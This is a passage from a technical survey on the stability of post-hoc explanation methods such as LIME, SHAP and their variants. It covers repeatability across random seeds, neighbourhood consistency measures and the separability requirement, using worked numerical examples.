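With 1,000 samples, a 5% error rate and a p-value of 0.2, the formula gives about 3,800 samples. A p-value of 0.4 raises this to about 42,000. Users therefore set a maximum. If n′ exceeds it, S-LIME runs one last time with that maximum and no tests.

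The maximum sample size matters most for ties. In the example function, x2 and x3 are equally correlated with the residual, so no sample size can establish a true leader. At a 5% error rate, the test fails about 98% of the time, however large n is. S-LIME will therefore usually increase n to the maximum, which takes the most computing time, and then select x2 or x3 by chance.

On the breast cancer case, Zhou and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 samples and compared 20 runs of each method. S-LIME selected the same first four features every time. Its five-feature sets had an average Jaccard index of 0.85, against 0.59 for LIME. A harder test used a recurrent neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs, 25 measurements at each of 24 hours. On two patients, LIME's indices were between 0.17 and 0.37, while S-LIME's were at least 0.78. But S-LIME could use up to 100,000 samples here, a hundred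 times as many as LIME. Zhou and colleagues also caution that a linear surrogate with a few features may not suit such a network, a problem that more stable feature selection would not fix.

### Why 16,384 samples were not enough

Drawing more samples sometimes does little to make explanations repeatable. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) used LIME to explain the classification of one image twice, with different random seeds and 16,384 samples per run. The two explanations were visibly different, with a Jaccard index below 0.4.

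They trace the problem to LIME's weights, exp(−D²/σ²), where D² is the number of greyed-out patches. With σ at 0.25, which they give as the default for images, each greyed-out patch multiplies the weight by e^−16, or about one ten-millionth. As they describe it, LIME keeps or greys out each patch with equal probability, so a typical sample of an image with 20 patches has ten greyed out and a weight of about 10^−70. Only about one sample in 50,000 has fewer than two greyed out, so a run of 16,384 samples will usually contain none. For an image with 40 patches, the figure is one in 27 billion, so even a thousand times as many samples would make little difference.

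With so little weight on the data, the ridge penalty dominates the fit and shrinks every score to nearly zero. The ranking then depends on which few samples happened to fall nearest the original image. An experiment by Tan and colleagues supports this account. Removing the weights made LIME more stable at small σ, while removing only the penalty helped much less.

The account depends on how LIME measures distance. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, note that it may use cosine distance instead. An image with half its patches removed then has a weight of about 0.25 at the same σ, which is large enough not to cause a problem. Users should check which distance their software uses before drawing more samples.

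*GLIME* fixes this by building the weights into the sampling. Its first version, GLIME-Binomial, keeps each patch with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)) and counts all samples equally. With unlimited samples, it gives the same scores as LIME. In the example function with σ = 1, it keeps each feature with probability 0.73, and the fit approaches (2, 0.73, 0.73) as before. But it wastes fewer samples than LIME. With 20 patches and σ = 1, 1,000 of LIME's weighted samples are equivalent to about 20 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size.

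Tan and colleagues compared explanations from ten seeds on 100 images. At the default σ of 0.25, LIME's Jaccard index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME-Binomial was stable with 200 to 400. That stability is weak evidence for GLIME-Binomial because, by the published formula, it greys out a given patch only about once in nine million draws at this σ. With 20 patches, a run of 400 samples would almost certainly consist of 400 copies of the original image. A ridge fit to identical copies gives every patch the same score, so the explanation would be repeatable but uninformative. The results at larger σ are better evidence, and GLIME-Binomial also needed fewer samples than LIME there.

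Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds small random noise to the input rather than greying out patches. Its surrogates fitted the model's local behaviour better than LIME's did. But its scores measure the effect of changing a feature slightly, whereas LIME's measure the effect of removing it. On the example function, its scores approach the gradients, (2, 1, 1).

### A wider kernel

A simpler way to avoid tiny weights is to increase σ. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) studied the effect on LIME in *OptiLIME*. A wider kernel gives weight to more samples over a wider area, so the surrogate's slope depends less on any few of them. But the surrogate then has to approximate the model over a larger region, where a straight line usually fits it less well.

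The example function shows both effects if we add 17 features that don't affect its output, for 20 in all. With 5,000 samples, no ridge penalty and a very wide kernel, the score for x2 is 0.5 and its standard deviation between runs is about 0.007. With σ = 1, the score is 0.73 and the standard deviation is about 0.04. The wide kernel's score is several times steadier, but its surrogate is less faithful to f. At the input, f gives 3, the wide-kernel surrogate gives 2.75, and the surrogate with σ = 1 gives 2.93.

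OptiLIME lets the user choose a target for R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. It then searches for the widest kernel that still meets the target. It scores each width by its R² and deducts twice any excess over the target, so the score peaks where R² equals the target. In one illustration the target was 0.9, and the search tried 20 random widths followed by 40 chosen ones. Trying many widths multiplies the computation needed for a single explanation. Zhou and colleagues point out that it also doesn't make LIME more stable at a given width.

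An R² target of 0.9 may be less strict than it sounds. On the example function, even the very wide kernel has an R² of 0.95, so OptiLIME would accept it, although its surrogate is off by 0.25 at the input being explained.

The trade-off is also only a tendency. Visani and colleagues demonstrated it mainly on a small data set with a single feature. Without the 17 ignored features, the explanation of the example function is as steady with σ = 1 as with a very wide kernel. A kernel can also be too narrow for both stability and fit. At the two smallest widths that Tan and colleagues tried, 0.25 and 0.5, LIME was unstable and its R² was close to zero. Visani and colleagues trace such poor fits to the ridge penalty and argue that LIME doesn't need one. The penalty helps with noisy data, but LIME is fitted to the model's own outputs, which contain no noise.

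### Explainers without chance

*DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) makes LIME deterministic by replacing its random perturbations with real training data. It first sorts the training rows into clusters by repeatedly merging the two most similar groups. To explain a prediction, it finds the training row nearest to the input, takes all the rows in that row's cluster, and fits a linear surrogate to the model's predictions for them.

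Zafar and Khan ran DLIME and LIME ten times each on one patient for every combination of three medical data sets and two models. They measured the Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index) between the resulting explanations. For DLIME the distance was always 0, because DLIME is deterministic. For LIME it was between 9% and 18% with random forests and between 39% and 58% with neural networks, although each run used 5,000 samples.

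DLIME's surrogate may fit badly because it is fitted only to existing rows. Zafar and Khan used two clusters for every data set. Their hepatitis data had 80 complete records with 20 features, and they used 80% of the records, or 64 rows, for training. The smaller cluster therefore held at most 32 rows, and some of those patients may have had little in common with the patient whose prediction was being explained. Zafar and Khan acknowledge that the number of records can affect accuracy. Visani and colleagues make the same criticism for regions with few training points. DLIME also needs access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

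Exact Shapley values avoid this problem because they have no sampling error and no surrogate that could fit badly. Tree SHAP computes them quickly for tree ensembles, but someone with a neural network and fifty features would have to switch models to get exact values. The background data also have to stay the same between runs, which is automatic if they include every training row.

### Does a fixed seed count?

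The simplest remedy is to fix the random seed, which makes LIME return the same explanation every time without extra samples or changes to the method. In their fact sheet on LIME, Sokol and Flach accept this as a way to control its instability, along with deterministic sampling. Honegger rejects it, arguing that a method fails the requirement if the user has to fix a seed to get the same explanation twice.

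Fixing the seed is useful because an auditor who knows the seed, the model and the software version can rerun the calculation and confirm that the explanation a lender gave an applicant is the one the calculation produced. Two applicants with identical profiles also get identical explanations, provided the software resets the seed before each explanation. If it sets the seed only once at the start of the day, the random draws for each applicant depend on how many applicants came earlier.

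But the auditor has confirmed only that the lender ran this calculation. Another seed would have given another explanation, and nothing about the model or the applicant gives a reason to prefer either seed. Suppose the lender would rather name x2 than x3 as the second most important factor in the example. When the number of random orders is odd, each seed has an even chance of producing that ranking, so at least one of ten seeds will almost certainly produce it. The lender can then publish that seed, and every rerun will reproduce the explanation.

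Contrary to Honegger's argument for the strict rule, an explainer with a random element can still be accurate. An estimate of x2 with a standard deviation of 0.005 is accurate enough for almost any purpose, while DLIME may be wrong even though it has no random element. Deterministic methods also contain arbitrary choices. DLIME would give different scores with three clusters instead of two, and SHAP with a fixed set of 100 background rows is repeatable only because somebody drew those rows once and kept them. The results of Hwang and colleagues suggest that a different 100 rows could change the leading feature.

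The two positions are closer than they seem, because Sokol and Flach add that explanations should ideally be almost the same whatever the sample. A fixed seed makes a calculation reproducible, but repeatability as defined here depends on whether changing the seed changes the explanation, which can only be tested by running the explainer with different seeds. Recent tests of LIME take this approach. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) varies the perturbation sample between runs while keeping the image, model and settings constant, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) also compares explanations from several random samples. Outside explainability, *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) defines stability across seeds for a model's predictions and achieves it by bagging, which averages many fitted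 models, rather than by fixing one seed.

A lender can record the seed for the auditor and also run other seeds to find out how much the explanation depends on the seed.

### Reporting the spread

An explainer can also keep its random element and show the user how much it affects the scores. Slack and colleagues built versions of LIME and Kernel SHAP, called BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, that attach a 95% credible interval to each score, which is a range that contains the score with 95% probability, given the samples so far. With the same weights, the score at the centre is the one that LIME or Kernel SHAP would have given, so it varies just as much between runs, but the user can see the uncertainty. For example, if the output is "x2: 0.53 ± 0.10, x3: 0.47 ± 0.10", the user can see that the intervals overlap and that the order of the two features is therefore unreliable.

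In an example from COMPAS, a data set on criminal defendants, the intervals from 100 samples overlapped so much that no feature was clearly the most important. With 2,000 samples, the intervals were narrow enough to rank the feature "Female" first.

Intervals like these are useful only if they are about the right width. Slack and colleagues computed them from 100 samples and checked how often they contained the score computed from 10,000 samples. Across 13 data sets and image classes, BayesLIME's intervals contained it 91% to 97% of the time and BayesSHAP's 88% to 98%. The method can also use a small first run to estimate how many more samples are needed to reach a given precision. For images of the handwritten digit 4, that estimate ranged from 200 to 20,000 at the stricter settings, so any single default sample size will be more than some inputs need and far too small for others.

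The intervals cover only sampling error. As the number of samples increases, BayesLIME's interval for x2 in the example narrows around 0.73 if σ = 1, while BayesSHAP's narrows around 0.5. Each interval is correct for its own surrogate, but neither shows that another reasonable method gives a different score. BayesLIME also reports a measure of how far the surrogate is from the model's outputs, which stays above zero even with unlimited samples if the model isn't linear near the input.

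For users who see only a ranked list, *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) tests which of the top ranks would hold up with new samples. At best, it could verify the top six. But at an error rate of 5%, it failed to verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. For those inputs, a lender would have to keep sampling or tell the applicant that the main reason is undecided.

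## Neighbourhood consistency: similar inputs, similar explanations

A repeatable explainer can still explain two nearly identical inputs quite differently. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022) point this out in *Is your explanation stable?* for gradient methods, which are deterministic but produce very different maps for similar images. If two loan applicants differ by one euro of income and get different main reasons for the same decision, rerunning the explainer with other seeds will not reveal the problem.

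*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives two arguments for requiring neighbourhood consistency. First, an explanation that is supposed to hold around an input should stay roughly constant near that input. Second, people use explanations to predict how the model would respond to a small change in the input, which only works if the explanation still applies after the change.

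### Ratios, maxima and averages

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure the requirement with a local Lipschitz estimate, the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input:

L(x) = max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of ‖E(f, x′) − E(f, x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

The formula has no seed term because it assumes a deterministic explainer. For LIME or sampled SHAP, the ratio also includes run-to-run variance.

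In the example function, the exact Shapley values at any input are (2·x1, x2·x3/2, x2·x3/2). Moving from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 1.1) raises the score of x2 from 0.5 to 0.55, a ratio of 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. The score of x3 rises by the same amount, so the ratio for the whole attribution is 0.71. The estimate uses the direction with the largest ratio, which is x1. Increasing x1 by 0.1 raises its score from 2 to 2.2, a ratio of 2.

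This is odd because x1 has the simplest effect, adding 2 per unit everywhere. Its Shapley value changes only because it measures a contribution, which grows with the feature. The gradients are (2, x3, x2), so the score of x1 never changes and the worst ratio is 1. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no value of L is ideal in itself and use L to compare methods. But a difference in L between a slope and a contribution can reflect the kind of score rather than its quality, so Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) are right to compare the two kinds separately in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*.

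Yeh and colleagues drop the division and use the largest change within a radius r, which they call max-sensitivity:

SENS_MAX(x, r) = max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of ‖E(f, x′) − E(f, x)‖

With r = 0.1, the max-sensitivity is 0.2 for the Shapley values and 0.1 for the gradients. It cannot exceed r times the Lipschitz estimate for the same radius. The two measures behave differently when an explanation jumps. In the one-feature network whose output rises to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, the gradient is 1 just below that point and 0 just above it. The ratio in the Lipschitz estimate therefore grows without limit as two inputs on either side of that point move closer together, while the max-sensitivity is 1.

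Yeh and colleagues estimate the maximum by random sampling, which can only underestimate it. A handwritten-digit image has 784 pixels, so a random step typically moves only about 1/28 of its length in any given direction. If the explanation is fragile in a single direction, random steps will mostly miss that fragility. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a guided search instead, with 200 evaluations for fast explainers and 40 for LIME and SHAP.

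An average over neighbours is easier to estimate than a maximum. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) uses the mean absolute difference between an input's attribution and those of its neighbours in the data. If the neighbours in the example are single steps of 0.1 in x1, x2 and x3, the Euclidean changes in attribution are 0.2, 0.07 and 0.07, so the average is 0.11 and the maximum is 0.2. Averages can hide rare jumps. If one neighbour in a hundred has a change of 1 and the others have none, the average is only 0.01. An average may be adequate for comparing explainers, but not for an applicant whose input is next to the jump.

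### Dividing by what the model did

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that these measures use only the distance between inputs and take for granted that the model behaves alike on both. They propose three relative measures. Each has the percentage change in the explanation as its numerator:

‖(E(f, x) − E(f, x′)) / E(f, x)‖

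The division is feature by feature. The denominators differ:

- Relative input stability divides by the percentage change in the input.
- Relative representation stability divides by the percentage change in the model's internal representation, such as the outputs of a hidden layer.
- Relative output stability divides by the change in the model's output scores before it turns them into a class.

All three take the maximum over neighbours with the same predicted class, and a small floor keeps the denominator above zero. Higher values mean less stability, despite the names.

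For the Shapley values of the example function, two steps from (1, 1, 1) give these ratios:

| Step | Absolute ratio | Relative to input | Relative to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in x1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 in x3 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The absolute ratio makes the step in x1 look worse, and both relative ratios make the step in x3 look worse. Percentages remove the effect of scale, which helps when explainers report scores of very different sizes. But a score that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 has changed by 100%, and the percentage change from a score of exactly zero is undefined. The floor does not help with either problem, since it applies only to the denominator.

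Another weakness of the representation measure is that it can differ between networks that compute the same function, because their internal representations can differ. Suppose a network computes 2·x1 and x2·x3 in its hidden layer and adds them. For the step in x3, one hidden unit changes by 10% and the ratio is 1.41. A second network adds 10 to the product in the hidden layer and subtracts 10 afterwards. It computes the same function and has the same Shapley values, but its hidden unit goes from 11 to 11.1, and the ratio is 15.6.

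Agarwal and colleagues tested six explainers and a random control on data about credit, bail and income, using 100 test inputs per data set and 50 perturbed copies of each input. None was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the output and representation measures, by 12.7% on average. Agarwal and colleagues also proved that relative input stability cannot exceed a multiple of relative representation stability, where the multiple depends on how steep the network's first layers are. This bound held in every test, but it is loose, averaging more than three times the measured value.

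### Which neighbours count

All these measures depend on what counts as a neighbour, and the choice can matter more than the formula. Take the Shapley values at (1, 1, 1) again, with a radius of 0.1, and restrict the inputs that can occur:

| Inputs allowed within 0.1 of (1, 1, 1) | Largest ratio |
|---|---|
| All | 2 |
| Only those with x1 = 1 | 1.04 |
| Only those with x1 = 1 and x2 + x3 = 2 | 0.04 |

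The second row would apply if x1 were a yes/no entry, and the third if x2 and x3 were also two shares of a fixed total. The explainer, model and input are the same in every row, but the result varies more than fiftyfold.

Adding random noise is the simplest way to make neighbours, but it ignores such restrictions and produces applicants with 1.03 children or shares that don't add up to the whole. The type of alteration matters too. Conti and colleagues cite a study of SHAP by Pawlicki, which found that randomly shuffling values disturbed the scores more than adding Gaussian noise or inserting medians.

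Another option is to use only neighbours that occur in the data. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did this for COMPAS, a data set on criminal defendants, because its features are categories and small numerical steps would be meaningless. They searched about 600 test cases for the pair with the largest ratio. However, there may be few such neighbours, and in data with many features the nearest case may not be very similar.

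A filter on the predicted class removes neighbours that the model classifies differently. If a lender approves applicants for whom f is at least 3, then (1, 1, 1) lies on the boundary and the filter drops about half of its neighbours, although the Shapley values change smoothly across the boundary. For an applicant far inside the approved region, the output can change a lot without the filter removing any neighbours.

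The strictest test searches for the nearby input whose explanation changes most. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found an almost invisible alteration to a photograph of a bull mastiff that completely changed the gradient map, although the network's probability for the breed only moved from 0.7308 to 0.7307. Across their experiments, methods that query the model on altered inputs, such as LIME, were less stable than gradient methods. LIME and SHAP had a smaller search budget, which can only have made them look more stable. Their results also vary between runs, which makes them look less stable, so the size of the gap is uncertain. LIME and SHAP were both stable for a linear classifier.

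A worst case found by search shows what an attacker could do or what could happen to an unlucky applicant, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary applicants are affected.

### Neighbours built from real data

To test ordinary variation, *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) uses medoids to build neighbours that stay close to the observed data. A medoid is the most central member of a cluster and, unlike an average, is a real row of the data.

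1. They sort a validation set into clusters of about ten rows each and find each cluster's medoid.
2. For each medoid, they store the nearest other medoids, five by default.
3. To perturb an input, they find its cluster and pick one of that cluster's stored medoids at random.
4. They move every numerical feature a small part of the way towards the chosen medoid. The share is random and averages 5% by default. Each categorical feature takes the medoid's value with a probability of 5%.
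5. They repeat this until they have 100 neighbours, and discard those with a different predicted class. They choose the settings for each data set so that at least 95% remain on average.
6. They explain the input and its neighbours, and average the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between the input's explanation and each of the others.

If the input is (1, 1, 1) and the medoid is (2, 3, 1), moving 5% of the way to the medoid gives (1.05, 1.1, 1). The Shapley values go from (2, 0.5, 0.5) to (2.1, 0.55, 0.55). The ranking is the same, so the correlation for this neighbour is 1, although the same explainer had a Lipschitz estimate of 2. The gradient scores go from (2, 1, 1) to (2, 1, 1.1), which breaks the tie between x2 and x3 and lowers the correlation to 0.87.

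In a last step, Vascotto and colleagues predict each input's score from the scores of similar validation rows. They call an input non-robust if its own score is below a threshold, usually 0.80. If its own score meets the threshold but the predicted score does not, they call it uncertain, because similar inputs tend to have unstable explanations.

They tested this with neural networks on eight tabular data sets, using three deterministic explainers. These were Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Layerwise Relevance Propagation, the last two of which pass the output back through the network's layers. They combined the three explanations in two ways, by a weighted average of the rankings and by a plain average of the scores. With averaged rankings, 63% of the inputs in the Adult income data were robust, 7% uncertain and 30% non-robust. How they combined the explanations made a large difference.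 In the cancer data, 62% of the inputs were robust with averaged rankings and 100% with averaged scores. In the white wine data, the figures were 7.5% and 56.5%.

Medoid neighbours gave higher robustness scores than random noise. Vascotto and colleagues had listed this in advance as a requirement for a good robustness score, so it is not independent evidence for the method. Part of the difference may also come from the size of the perturbations. At the default settings, noise moves each numerical feature by about 5% of a standard deviation, while the medoid method moves it by 5% of the distance to a nearby medoid, which is probably less in most cases.

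As a better check, they trained three networks of similar accuracy on each data set and tested whether robust explanations occurred where the networks agreed on the prediction. In the HELOC credit data, the networks disagreed on 18% of the robust inputs and 44% of the non-robust ones. In the cancer and beans data, the rates hardly differed. They summarise the separation with the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. The medoid neighbourhood had the best value in five of the seven data sets where the calculation was possible. Random noise was best in the other two, including Adult, where it scored 0.83 against 0.70. Agreement between networks is also an indirect standard, because networks tend to disagree near the boundary between classes. A score that only detected closeness to the boundary would therefore do well even if the explanations were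 poor.

In a follow-up, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, averaged explanations from three different models: a neural network, a random forest, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns an input to the commonest class among the most similar training rows. They kept only neighbours that left all three predictions unchanged. The average was never the most robust of the four:

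| Data set | Nearest neighbours | Random forest | Neural network | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 61.1 | 88.7 | 85.0 | 74.6 |
| Bank | 52.3 | 73.5 | 78.7 | 65.8 |
| HELOC | 71.0 | 80.6 | 84.2 | 77.9 |
| Cancer | 83.3 | 81.1 | 98.4 | 84.9 |
| White wine | 69.6 | 66.6 | 93.0 | 66.7 |

The values are mean rank correlations in per cent. In the check against agreement between models, the average came first only on the cancer data, where it tied with the random forest and the models disagreed on just 4 of 50 inputs. Vascotto and colleagues present the average as a conservative explanation that takes several models into account, but it is unclear what the average explains. If a neural network turned an applicant down, the reasons do not include how a nearest-neighbour classifier works, because that classifier had no part in the decision.

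In an appendix comparison on the neural network alone, DeepLIFT scored between 79% and 98%, LIME between 18% and 56%, and SHAP between 9% and 36%. Some of this gap would remain even if the neighbours were exact copies of the input, because LIME and SHAP can explain the same input differently from one run to the next.

### When the model itself changes sharply

A critic can accept all the measurements and still deny that a large change in the explanation is a fault, because an accurate explanation has to differ when the model treats two similar inputs differently. Suppose a model outputs 2·x1 + x2 if x3 is at least 1, and 2·x1 otherwise. The Shapley values are (2, 0.5, 0.5) at (1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0) at (1, 1, 0.99), so the attributions change about 71 times as much as the input. Both attributions are correct, and a smoother explainer would have to get at least one of them wrong.

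One reply, from Gan and colleagues, is to require similar explanations only when both the inputs and the outputs are similar. This condition excludes the pair above, because the output falls from 3 to 2, but keeps the bull mastiff example, where the probability hardly changed.

A model can reach the same output by different routes. The function max(x1, x2) gives 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1). The gradient is (1, 0) at the first point, where x1 alone sets the output, and (0, 1) at the second, where x2 does. The gradient therefore changes 100 times as much as the input, while the output stays the same. Agarwal and colleagues describe such cases in networks that use different neurons to arrive at the same class. They trained a small network on two rings of points and found perturbed inputs that kept their class, although their internal representations looked like those of the other class.

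The other reply is to scale by the model's own change, which works well for the threshold. The percentage change in the explanation is 1.41 and the output changes by 1, so the output ratio is 1.41, the same as for the harmless step from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 1.1). Scaling fails for the maximum, because the output does not change and the denominator takes its minimum value. The representation measure can detect the switch if a hidden unit turns off between the two inputs, but then the result depends on how the network is built.

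The maximum also shows that the objection is partly about what the explainer is meant to measure. With a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley values are (0.505, 0.495) at the first input and (0.495, 0.505) at the second, so the ratio of the change in explanation to the change in input is only 1. The gradient flips between the two inputs because it describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, while Shapley values describe the effect of removing a feature, which is nearly the same at both. A user who wants to know about removal can therefore use Shapley values and avoid the gradient's jump.

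Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola make a related distinction based on what the explanation is for. If an image classifier relies partly on background noise, in a way that differs from image to image, an explanation meant for debugging the classifier should include the noise. An explanation meant for learning about the subject of the images should leave the noise out, so it may need to be more stable than the model.

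Yeh and colleagues offer a standard that does not depend on purpose. They measure infidelity, the error made by someone who uses the scores to predict how the output responds to a perturbation I:

INFD = average over I of (I·E(f, x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* proves that if an explanation varies much more than the model does around some input, its infidelity must be large somewhere nearby. Variation that matches the model's is therefore acceptable, but the excess is a fault in the explainer. Judging explainers by sensitivity alone would favour one that gives every input the same scores.

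### What a user has to know about the model

Whether a user can learn anything about other inputs from an explanation also depends on how sharply the model can change. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) study this for tabular data in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They start from what the user knows in advance, such as that the model is a decision tree of limited depth. The prediction rules out some of the models that fit this description, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the predictions the model could make on a random sample of other inputs.

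Gradients fail this test if the user knows only that the model is differentiable. They fail even if the user also knows an upper limit on the model's slope, because the model could still have a tiny wiggle at the explained input, with a gradient unrelated to its course elsewhere. They become informative if the gradient itself can change only at a limited rate β. In that case, for a step δ from the explained input,

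|f(x + δ) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·δ| ≤ β‖δ‖²/2

In the example function, β is 1. A user who knows this and knows that the gradient at (1, 1, 1) is (2, 1, 1) can predict the output anywhere within 0.1 of that point with an error of at most 0.005.

The rate β is a Lipschitz constant for the gradient explanation, so here neighbourhood consistency justifies applying the explanation to other inputs. Günther and colleagues also prove that it is enough for the gradient to be stable around the explained input, without any restriction on the model elsewhere.

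However, the user has to know that stability holds, and testing sampled neighbours cannot establish this for certain. Günther and colleagues extend their negative results to any finite number of explanations. If the model may be arbitrarily complex, it can behave erratically between the sampled points even when a hundred explanations match. They leave open whether such evidence could support probable conclusions, which would be enough for most users.

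Exact SHAP values for decision trees are informative if the tree's depth has a known limit K, but not if the tree may be arbitrarily deep. This guarantee can be weak because the proof uses samples with more points than the tree can have leaves, and a tree of depth 20 can have about a million leaves. Günther and colleagues regard informativeness as a minimum requirement that does not by itself make an explanation useful.

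### Is instability built in?

Leonelli's position paper *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) treats instability as a reason to give up post-hoc explanation altogether. It proposes routing language models' decisions through Bayesian networks, explicit diagrams of probabilistic dependence that people can inspect beforehand. The paper argues that the instability of post-hoc explanations is "not a correctable limitation of specific methods" but follows from approximating a complex function with a simpler one. As evidence, it cites work by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who drew a different conclusion from their results and suggested ways to make explainers more robust.

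Taken literally, the claim is false. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how quickly explanations from SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous features, can change with the input. If the model's gradient never exceeds G and the explainer perturbs inputs with noise of standard deviation σ, the explanation's Lipschitz constant is at most G/(2σ), regardless of the number of features.

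The flat network's gradient drops from 1 to 0 at x = 1. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1, averaged over unlimited noisy copies, gives 0.84 at x = 0.9, 0.5 at x = 1 and 0.16 at x = 1.1. The theorem limits the ratio to 5, and the steepest actual ratio is about 4. Part of Leonelli's claim is still defensible, because the limit in the formula rises in proportion to the model's steepness. Lowering it requires more noise, which makes the explanation describe a wider region, as a wider kernel does in LIME.

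A wider region makes an explanation less faithful for some uses but not for others. At x = 0.9, the plain gradient of 1 is exact for infinitesimal steps, but it wrongly predicts that the output will keep rising beyond x = 1. Sarpong and Commey conclude that the tension is between fidelity at the input and fidelity averaged over its neighbourhood, rather than strictly between stability and fidelity. Yeh and colleagues found that smoothing often improves both of their measures. For plain gradients on handwritten digits, it cut max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94 but max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15.

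Extreme values can distort an average, so Gan and colleagues use the median. They explain many noisy copies of the input, compute a confidence interval for each feature's median score, and average only the scores inside it. If nine copies give a feature 0.5 and the tenth gives it 10, the mean is 1.45 and the median is still 0.5.

Dhurandhar and colleagues redesigned the surrogate in a method called LINEX (Locally Invariant Explanations). LINEX draws two or more resampled sets of perturbed inputs, called environments. Each environment has its own coefficient for every feature, limited to between −γ and γ, and the explanation is the sum of each feature's coefficients across environments. LINEX adjusts one environment's coefficients at a time so that the sum best fits that environment's data, and it stops when no environment's coefficients change any more.

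Suppose γ is 1 and the best coefficient for a feature is 0.6 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. The first environment's share rises until it reaches the limit of 1, the second's falls to −0.6, and the sum settles at 0.4. If the best coefficients are instead 0.6 and −0.4, the shares end up at 1 and −1, and the feature gets a coefficient of zero. Averaging would give 0.5 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that, for two environments with independent features, LINEX returns the coefficient that is smaller in magnitude if the signs agree and zero if they do not.

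On the Iris flower data, the mean difference between neighbours' attributions was 0.319 for LIME, 0.143 for an averaged version of LIME and 0.044 for LINEX. Some of this improvement is automatic, because LINEX chooses the smaller coefficient, which shrinks the scores and therefore the differences between them. Shrinkage is unlikely to explain all of it, since LINEX approximated the model about as well as LIME did. LINEX's coefficients also changed sign less often between neighbours, which matters to an applicant who wants to know whether a higher income helps or hurts.

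On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, LINEX was more stable than MeLIME, a version of LIME that generates realistic neighbours, but imitated the model less accurately. The difference between neighbours' explanations fell from 0.007 with MeLIME to 0.002 with LINEX, while the error in imitating the model rose from 0.001 to 0.100. Dhurandhar and colleagues reply that LINEX still picked out the salient parts of the images. That is a judgement about which parts a sensible model would use, and the explained model may have used others.

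## Separability: different inputs, different explanations

Shrinking an explainer's scores makes it more stable, and an explainer whose scores never change is the extreme case. If it returns (3, 2, 1) for every input to every model, the distance between its runs is 0, its rank correlation between neighbours is 1 and its Lipschitz estimate is 0, so no other explainer can beat it on repeatability or neighbourhood consistency. The requirements that explanations stay constant therefore need to be paired with a requirement that explanations differ for different inputs.

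Honegger supplies one in the separability axiom: if two inputs differ, their explanations must differ too.

d(x, x′) ≠ 0 ⇒ d(E(f, x), E(f, x′)) > 0

Honegger argues for separability with the example of two houses that a model prices at 400,000 each. If the houses have different features, Honegger reasons, the explanations of their prices must have different scores, even though the prices are equal. The test is to explain a representative set of distinct inputs and look for duplicate explanations. Honegger treats the result as a matter of degree, so ten duplicates in twenty thousand cases would not disqualify an explainer, and rates LIME and SHAP by the percentage of cases that comply.

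### When two inputs deserve the same explanation

Honegger limits the axiom to models that have no more degrees of freedom than their prediction function needs. For example, a fraud detector for card payments might take the weather as an input but not use it. Two payments that differ only in the weather, one with "rain" and the other with "sun", should then get the same explanation. Without the weather entry the payments are identical, so repeatability requires identical explanations.

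The proviso is hard to apply because the user has to know which features the model ignores, and people often run an explainer to find that out. It also doesn't cover features that matter only some of the time. If a decision tree uses income only to check whether it exceeds 50,000, two otherwise identical applicants with incomes of 60,000 and 61,000 take the same path. They should get the same explanation, even though the model uses income.

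The example function gives a cleaner counterexample because every difference between the inputs affects the calculation. Its exact Shapley values are (2, 0.5, 0.5) at both (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 0.5), because the product x2·x3 is 1 in both cases. Similarly, a model that values building plots by area would have the same explanation for a plot of 20 by 30 metres and one of 15 by 40. Splitting the credit for 600 square metres evenly between the two sides does not seem wrong in either case.

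Exact Shapley values do satisfy a narrower requirement. If the baseline is fixed, two inputs with different predictions always have different Shapley values, because the values sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output. Plain gradients do not meet this requirement. The example function outputs 3 at (1, 1, 1) and 11 at (5, 1, 1), but its gradient is (2, 1, 1) at both. A linear model has the same gradient at every input, so a gradient explainer applied to it is indistinguishable from one that returns constant scores. The gradient explanation is still correct, because the model's slopes are the same everywhere.

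### How noise helps an explainer pass

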